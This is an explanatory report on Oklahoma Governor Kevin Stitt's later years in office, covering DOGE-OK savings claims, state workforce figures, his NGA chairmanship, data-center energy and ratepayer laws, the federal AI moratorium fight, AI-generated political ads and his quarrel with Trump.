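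Even at face value, $65.7 million is about 0.2% of the roughly $34 billion in agency budgets that Nuttle reviewed. The legislature's annual appropriations grew from $7.4 billion in the 2019 fiscal year to $12.2 billion in 2025, an increase far larger than any savings DOGE-OK claimed. About $1 billion of that increase was road and teacher-pension money that the state had not previously counted as appropriations. Without it, appropriations still rose by about half, before adjusting for inflation. Stitt does not control appropriations alone, since legislators write the budget.

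The most useful technology in Nuttle's report was a system for analysing purchases, which had reviewed $29.4 billion in purchase orders within weeks and flagged $190 million in purchase-card transactions for checking. OMES had acquired it in 2022 after an audit by LOFT, the legislative watchdog that Stitt's administration had accused of pursuing an agenda.

### The $157 million in health grants

DOGE-OK's biggest claim was separate from these totals. In *DOGE-OK Identifies $157M in Wasteful Health Grants, Moves to Cut Bureaucracy* (2025), the Oklahoma Governor's Office announced that the state could return more than $157 million in federal health grants because they duplicated other work or exceeded what Oklahoma needed. It said services would not suffer.

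Nuttle's list contains 15 grants worth $157.6 million. One grant accounts for $132.3 million, or 84%. It pays for testing and surveillance of infectious diseases, including laboratory work, wastewater testing and better data systems. The full award was $354 million and covered August 2019 to July 2027. Another $15 million came from a vaccination programme for children. The other 13 grants totalled about $10 million and paid for work such as diabetes prevention, newborn hearing tests and tracking drug overdoses.

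The state may have been right about the largest grant. A disease-surveillance award that spanned the pandemic could easily have had money left over, and returning unneeded money is reasonable. But the report gives only one line of justification, that the funding exceeded the amount needed. It does not explain how much testing the state expected to do by 2027 or what would happen in another outbreak. "Wasteful" is also a strong word for money the state had not spent.

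All of the $157.6 million was federal money, so returning it would not reduce Oklahoma's own spending by that amount. Two of the grants required state matching funds, and giving up part of those grants would save the state about $247,000. The remaining savings would benefit federal taxpayers, including Oklahomans, if the federal government did not spend the money elsewhere.

Some of Nuttle's other health proposals could save the state more, but they depended on federal action. He estimated that Oklahoma would save $20 million a year, and the federal government $40 million, if Congress let states check more often whether children still qualified for Medicaid. He also wanted states to have more choice over covering drugs that regulators had approved before final proof that they worked. One such drug, Makena, is a better example of waste than most of the grants, because Oklahoma's Medicaid programme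 had paid about $40 million for it and it later left the market as ineffective.

### The number of state employees

Stitt's promise to have fewer state employees than in 2019 is easier to check than the savings. By Nuttle's figures, the number of employees fell from 30,844 in 2019 to 30,276 in 2022. It then rose every year, reaching 31,664 in March 2025, 820 more than in 2019. The governor's office nevertheless said the state was on track to have fewer employees by 2026.

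It also pointed out that Oklahoma's population had grown faster than its state workforce. Between 2019 and 2025 the population rose by 4.2% and the number of state employees by 2.7%. This is a fair defence of Stitt's management, since more residents need more services. But it doesn't show that he kept his promise, which was about the number of employees and made no allowance for population. The defence also doesn't apply to the period since he turned to AI and DOGE-OK, because the workforce grew by 4.6% from 2022 to 2025 and the population by only 2.5%.

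The latest official count, from DOGE-OK's web page *Oklahoma Division of Government Efficiency*, last updated on 2 March 2026, is higher still at 32,289 employees, 1,445 (4.7%) more than in 2019. If the population kept growing at its recent rate, it was about 5% larger than in 2019 by then, so the gap between population growth and workforce growth that the governor's office had stressed was almost gone.

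Counts of state employees vary. OMES gave KGOU a figure of 31,262 in February 2025, about 400 below the figure in Nuttle's report a month later, and the 2026 page does not define "employee." None of these counts is below 30,844, however. They also exclude public colleges, where full-time-equivalent employment fell from about 33,100 in fiscal year 2014 to 29,200 in 2023. Including the colleges would make the trend look better for Stitt, but employment there began falling before he took office.

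By the state's own figures, agencies would have had to cut more than 1,445 jobs between March 2026 and the end of Stitt's term in January 2027 for him to keep his promise. They had taken longer than that to add the last 625 jobs.

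## The National Governors Association and state power over AI, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, governors meeting in Colorado Springs elected Stitt chair of the NGA, which represents them in Washington and helps them exchange ideas. The role gave him a national platform, whereas his push to automate and shrink government had applied only to Oklahoma.

The chair serves for about a year, picks a theme and leads meetings on it, but cannot tell other governors what to do. According to the National Governors Association, a nine-member executive committee, which includes the chair and vice chair, guides the organisation. The vice chair is next in line to be chair and oversees the NGA's research office, the Center for Best Practices. Stitt had spent the previous year as vice chair under Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, succeeded Stitt as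 vice chair.

### Reigniting the American Dream

Stitt called his theme "Reigniting the American Dream" and introduced it with the story of his rise from "a shy pastor's kid" to governor, according to the National Governors Association's *Unlocking Opportunities to Achieve the American Dream*. The theme's three pillars were entrepreneurship and good jobs, education with more real work experience, and energy, which the NGA summed up as "powering our AI future".

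Stitt led meetings in Switzerland, Austin, Washington and Philadelphia. The National Governors Association's *Energizing the American Dream in Philadelphia* describes the last one, on 16 April 2026, where five governors talked mostly about permits and electricity prices. Stitt said the United States was among the slowest developed countries at approving new projects. He wanted Congress to change the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. He also said he had just appointed a US senator specifically to push for faster permits. The new senator, Alan Armstrong, was a Tulsa energy executive who replaced Markwayne Mullin, the new secretary of homeland security.

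By the end of the year, Stitt's initiative had produced a documentary, a collection of energy policies for states and a compact on entrepreneurship. The National Governors Association's *NGA Commends Chair Gov. Stitt and Bipartisan Work* lists 29 states and territories in the compact, which grew out of Stitt's order creating a chief entrepreneurial officer for Oklahoma. These are modest results, though the chair of a voluntary association has few ways to get bigger ones. The most concrete reform discussed in Philadelphia was Delaware's six-month limit on state permit decisions, which had taken an average of 18 to 24 months. Governor Matt Meyer, a Democrat who had joined Stitt's trip to Switzerland, had set the limit. He linked it to Stitt's theme, but he had reasons of his own, including the nine-year wait his wife's overcrowded emergency room faced to expand.

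### Data centers and their power plants

AI systems run in data centers, warehouses of computers that can use as much electricity as a town. Stitt wanted more of them in Oklahoma. "We don't need to be scared about data centers," he said in a television interview, which Oklahoma Energy Today reported in *Governor Stitt urges support for data centers* in December 2025.

He acknowledged why people might object. A utility may have to build new power plants and lines to serve a very large new customer, and it usually recovers such costs through its rates, so households can end up paying part of the bill. Stitt's answer was behind-the-meter power, which a customer generates and uses on its own site without passing it through the public grid.

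In May 2025, he had signed Senate Bill 480, a law to encourage this. Brad Boles, a Republican who co-wrote it, said state law had neither allowed nor forbidden companies to generate their own power. Southwest Ledger's *New state law clears path for power plant and data center* explained that a company producing electricity for a specific customer no longer counts as a "public utility", provided nobody resells the power to the public. The Oklahoma Corporation Commission, which oversees utilities, therefore does not regulate the company. A data center that uses such a plant can also avoid waiting years for a grid connection.

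Developers who use the law must include natural gas in their plants but can add wind or solar. Boles said legislators wanted to support the oil and gas industry. That is hard to reconcile with Stitt's complaint in the December interview about governments "putting their thumbs on the scale" in energy.

Few data centers have taken up the offer. Most of those planned for Oklahoma intended to use the grid, according to Oklahoma Voice's *Some data centers are building their own power plants*, published in August 2026. Google had agreed to buy power from Oklahoma Gas & Electric for three sites, and the developer of the largest proposed data center also chose a utility. Grid power in Oklahoma is cheap and reliable, and a company that leaves the grid bears the risk of a breakdown. Gas turbines are also scarce, and Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, said buyers not already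 in line probably wouldn't get one until the 2030s. Boles thought it would take several years to judge the law, which is reasonable given how long a power plant takes to build. So far, though, the law has done little to protect household bills, because most planned data centers would still draw on the grid.

Most of that protection will have to come from House Bill 2992, which Stitt signed on 11 May 2026. KGOU's *Stitt signs bill to prevent higher utility costs from data centers* (2026) reported that the law requires electricity suppliers to set separate terms for very large customers. Foley & Lardner's *Proposed Legislation Pending in Oklahoma State Legislature*, which summarized the bill before it passed, put the threshold at 75 megawatts of new demand and said companies that build their own generation would be exempt. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, supported the law. How well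 it works will depend on the prices the Corporation Commission approves, and in August the commission was still reviewing the utilities' proposals.

Senator Grant Green, a farmer who wrote the behind-the-meter law and co-wrote HB 2992, also said he feared that data centers would ruin thousands of acres of farmland and "drain all the local resources", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Boles, Green Applaud Governor for Signing Bill Protecting Consumers* (2026). Many data centers use water for cooling. HB 2992 requires developers to tell county commissioners and adjoining landowners about their plans, but allows developers up to 60 days after the land deal to do so. Neighbours may therefore find out too late to stop a sale.

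Stitt also signed Senate Bill 259, which strengthens groundwater protections and requires more reporting of water use. At a ceremony for the two laws on 6 August 2026, he said of HB 2992, "This is going to protect ratepayers" (Oklahoma Business Voice's *Stitt signs data center ratepayer protection measure* (2026)). Private gas plants would relieve some of the strain on the grid, but they also pollute, which neither law was designed to address.

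### The AI moratorium

In Philadelphia, Stitt argued that energy policy should differ from state to state. He had applied the same principle to AI a year earlier, when Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years.

They put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most disputed bills need. Because such a bill has to deal with the budget, the Senate version tied the moratorium to federal money. On 27 June 2025, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Senate's rules, accepted the provision as long as its conditions applied only to $500 million in AI grants, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*.

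Stitt publicly opposed it twice that day. He and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, said states needed flexibility to meet their own "economic, social, and public safety needs" (Oklahoma Governor's Office, *Oklahoma Governor Kevin Stitt, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro Issue Joint Statement*, 2025). He also signed a 2025 letter to congressional leaders from 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas.

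In the letter, the governors praised the rest of the bill and accepted that the United States was competing with China over AI. But they argued that states had already shown they could protect people without holding the industry back. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required companies to disclose when a customer was dealing with AI. The moratorium would block such laws before Congress had written federal rules. The governors also objected to making so large a change through a budget bill without a proper public debate.

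The letter overstated the effect of the Senate version, saying it would strip states of the right to regulate AI "in any way". Under the parliamentarian's ruling, a state could have kept its laws by giving up its share of the grants, which for most states would have been a fairly small loss.

Supporters of federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, also have a serious argument. An AI company usually offers the same model across the country, so it may have to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, and Oklahomans could end up living with rules written in California. Small companies would find it hardest to keep track of 50 sets of laws. Stitt had faced this problem at Gateway, which needed licences from dozens of states and got into trouble with several of their regulators. A national standard would solve the problem, but the moratorium didn't include one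 and would have left many uses of AI with no specific rules.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz of Texas, the provision's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise failed.

President Trump tried again with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states that had them. According to Oklahoma Energy Today's *Trump AI Order Could Impact Oklahoma AI Laws* (2025), White House aide Will Scharf said state regulation could "potentially cripple the industry". The administration said it would leave child safety laws alone.

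Stitt does not appear to have commented on the order. In his interview about data centers that month he defended "this federalist idea that Oklahoma's different than Texas", but he was talking about energy projects. His apparent silence is notable because his arguments against the moratorium would apply to much of the order. The order had little practical effect on Oklahoma, which had hardly any AI laws for the administration to challenge.

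### What Oklahoma did with its freedom

In 2025 Stitt signed House Bill 1364, which made it a crime to share AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent. On 12 May 2026 he signed Senate Bill 1734, which requires public school teachers to review anything AI produces before using it in class and prohibits schools from relying mainly on AI to decide grades or whether a pupil moves up a year. The bill also requires local school boards to adopt AI policies and schools to tell parents every year how their children's classes use AI.

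Most other proposals failed. An "AI Bill of Rights" passed the House in 2024 but died in a Senate committee. In 2025 legislators shelved a bill that would have sorted AI systems into four levels of risk and banned the most dangerous uses, such as social scoring. Cody Maynard, a Republican, got three bills through the House in 2026, but all of them stalled in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*. One would have protected children from harmful chatbots, and another would have declared that AI systems are not legal persons. The third would have required human oversight and public disclosure when state agencies use AI, much as Stitt's AI task force had recommended.

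Legislators are mainly responsible for those failures, and a state can also use its flexibility to regulate lightly. But Oklahoma is a weak example for the governors' claim that states were already protecting their citizens.

Other states have gone much further. California and New York require developers of the largest AI models to have plans for preventing catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. In his two statements against the moratorium, Stitt did not mention dangers of that kind or the possibility that people could lose control of AI, and he does not appear to have discussed them elsewhere. He may have come closest in his 2023 order, where he asked the task force for rules to keep humans in control of the state's own systems.

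### The political ads

AI-generated advertisements in the race to succeed Stitt prompted him to demand a new law. In 2026 a group called Make Oklahoma Great Again, which did not reveal its donors, ran the ads against Republican candidates for governor. One showed Mike Mazzei, Stitt's former budget secretary, hugging Hillary Clinton. Another mocked Charles McCall, the former House speaker, with invented scenes based on one of his real advertisements. The group spent $3.8 million on ads against Mazzei in one quarter, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026).

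On 15 May Stitt wrote on X that he was seriously considering a special session to "outlaw deceptive AI generated political content in Oklahoma elections" (KGOU's *With legislative session over, next moves are up to Governor Stitt* (2026)). He repeated the idea on CNN on 8 June, saying voters needed accurate information.

Stitt had a political interest in the matter. The group's ads flattered Attorney General Gentner Drummond, a Republican candidate who had fought Stitt for years, and some people accused Drummond's campaign of being behind them. Drummond had sued Stitt and two political groups in May, alleging they had worked together on ads attacking him. But Drummond also called for a ban on AI manipulation, and so many politicians had become targets that concern about it was no longer limited to one side.

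A governor can call a special session but cannot make legislators pass a bill, and legislators had already rejected several bills on this subject in 2026. One of them, House Bill 3299, would have required political ads to disclose AI-altered images, with up to a year in jail for violations. The First Amendment protects political speech, including much false speech, so courts are more likely to accept a disclosure requirement than a ban. Tennessee requires disclosures, while Maryland prohibits political deepfakes. By August 2026, 31 states had some kind of rule.

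Stitt appears never to have called the session. In September the Oklahoma Ethics Commission was still discussing disclosure rules, which the legislature would have to consider. Pryor (2026) reported in *AI in political advertising unregulated in Oklahoma* that nothing had changed as the general election approached. Lawmakers will probably return to the subject in their 2027 session, after Stitt has left office.

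### The quarrel with Trump

Stitt's position as NGA chair also brought him into conflict with President Trump. Governors normally hold a business meeting at the White House during the association's winter gathering, and the NGA had scheduled the 2026 meeting for 20 February. On 6 February The New York Times reported that Trump did not want to invite Democrats.

Stitt wrote to his fellow governors on Monday, 9 February, that the White House had told NGA staff it would invite only Republicans to the meeting. He said the association was dropping the meeting from its programme because it represented all 55 governors. He urged them not to let "one divisive action" divide them, according to NonDoc's *Trump-Stitt tiff*.

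Two days later Stitt spoke to Trump by telephone. He then wrote to the governors again, saying that Trump was inviting all of them to a breakfast meeting on 20 February and had always meant to, and that he and Trump had cleared up a "misunderstanding in scheduling". But in a social media post the same day, Trump called Stitt a "RINO" ("Republican in name only") and said Stitt's first letter was false. Trump said he had invited every governor except Moore and Polis, whom he considered unworthy. In later posts he called Stitt "very mediocre" and claimed credit for his re-election in 2022.

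The NGA's account supports Stitt. Sloan and Cappelletti (2026) report in *Trump attacked this GOP governor while claiming Democrats were always included* that the NGA's chief executive, Brandon Tatum, said only Republicans had received invitations to the business meeting as of Tuesday evening. Tatum was not neutral, but the White House press secretary also defended that day the president's right to invite whomever he liked, an unlikely reply if every governor had already been invited.

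Stitt called the affair "a non-issue". He had got what he wanted on the invitations, and the Associated Press article *Oklahoma Gov. Kevin Stitt has thoughts about toning down political fights* (Sloan, 2026) later credited him with making Trump reverse course. Oklahoma Republicans gave him little support. Drummond agreed with Trump, McCall threatened to take Oklahoma out of the NGA, and another candidate, Chip Keating, promised to stop paying its dues. Cyndi Munson, the leading Democrat in the race, thanked Stitt for standing up for Democratic governors.

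### Leaving office

At the NGA's summer meeting in Oklahoma City on 1 August 2026, Stitt handed the chair to Moore, one of the two governors Trump had tried to exclude. Mike Braun of Indiana, a Republican, became vice chair, and Stitt stayed on the executive committee. At the meeting, the NGA also announced a $1 million partnership to help states retrain workers and support them through job changes caused by AI, according to the National Governors Association (2026).

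Mazzei won the Republican runoff later that month with Trump's endorsement, and on 3 November he beat Munson in the election to succeed Stitt. He led by almost 70,000 votes with most precincts counted (Siatkowski, Liese and colleagues, 2026, *Mike Mazzei clears path to Oklahoma governor's mansion*). AI-generated ads had targeted Mazzei, but he had been vaguer than Drummond about what to do, saying only that people should deal with AI "appropriately and respectfully" and stick to the facts.

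Stitt's term ends on 11 January 2027. He has ruled out running for the Senate seat he appointed someone to fill, and Norman reported in *Stitt final year* that he wanted neither a permanent role in Washington nor a place on a national ticket. He plans to return to the private sector.
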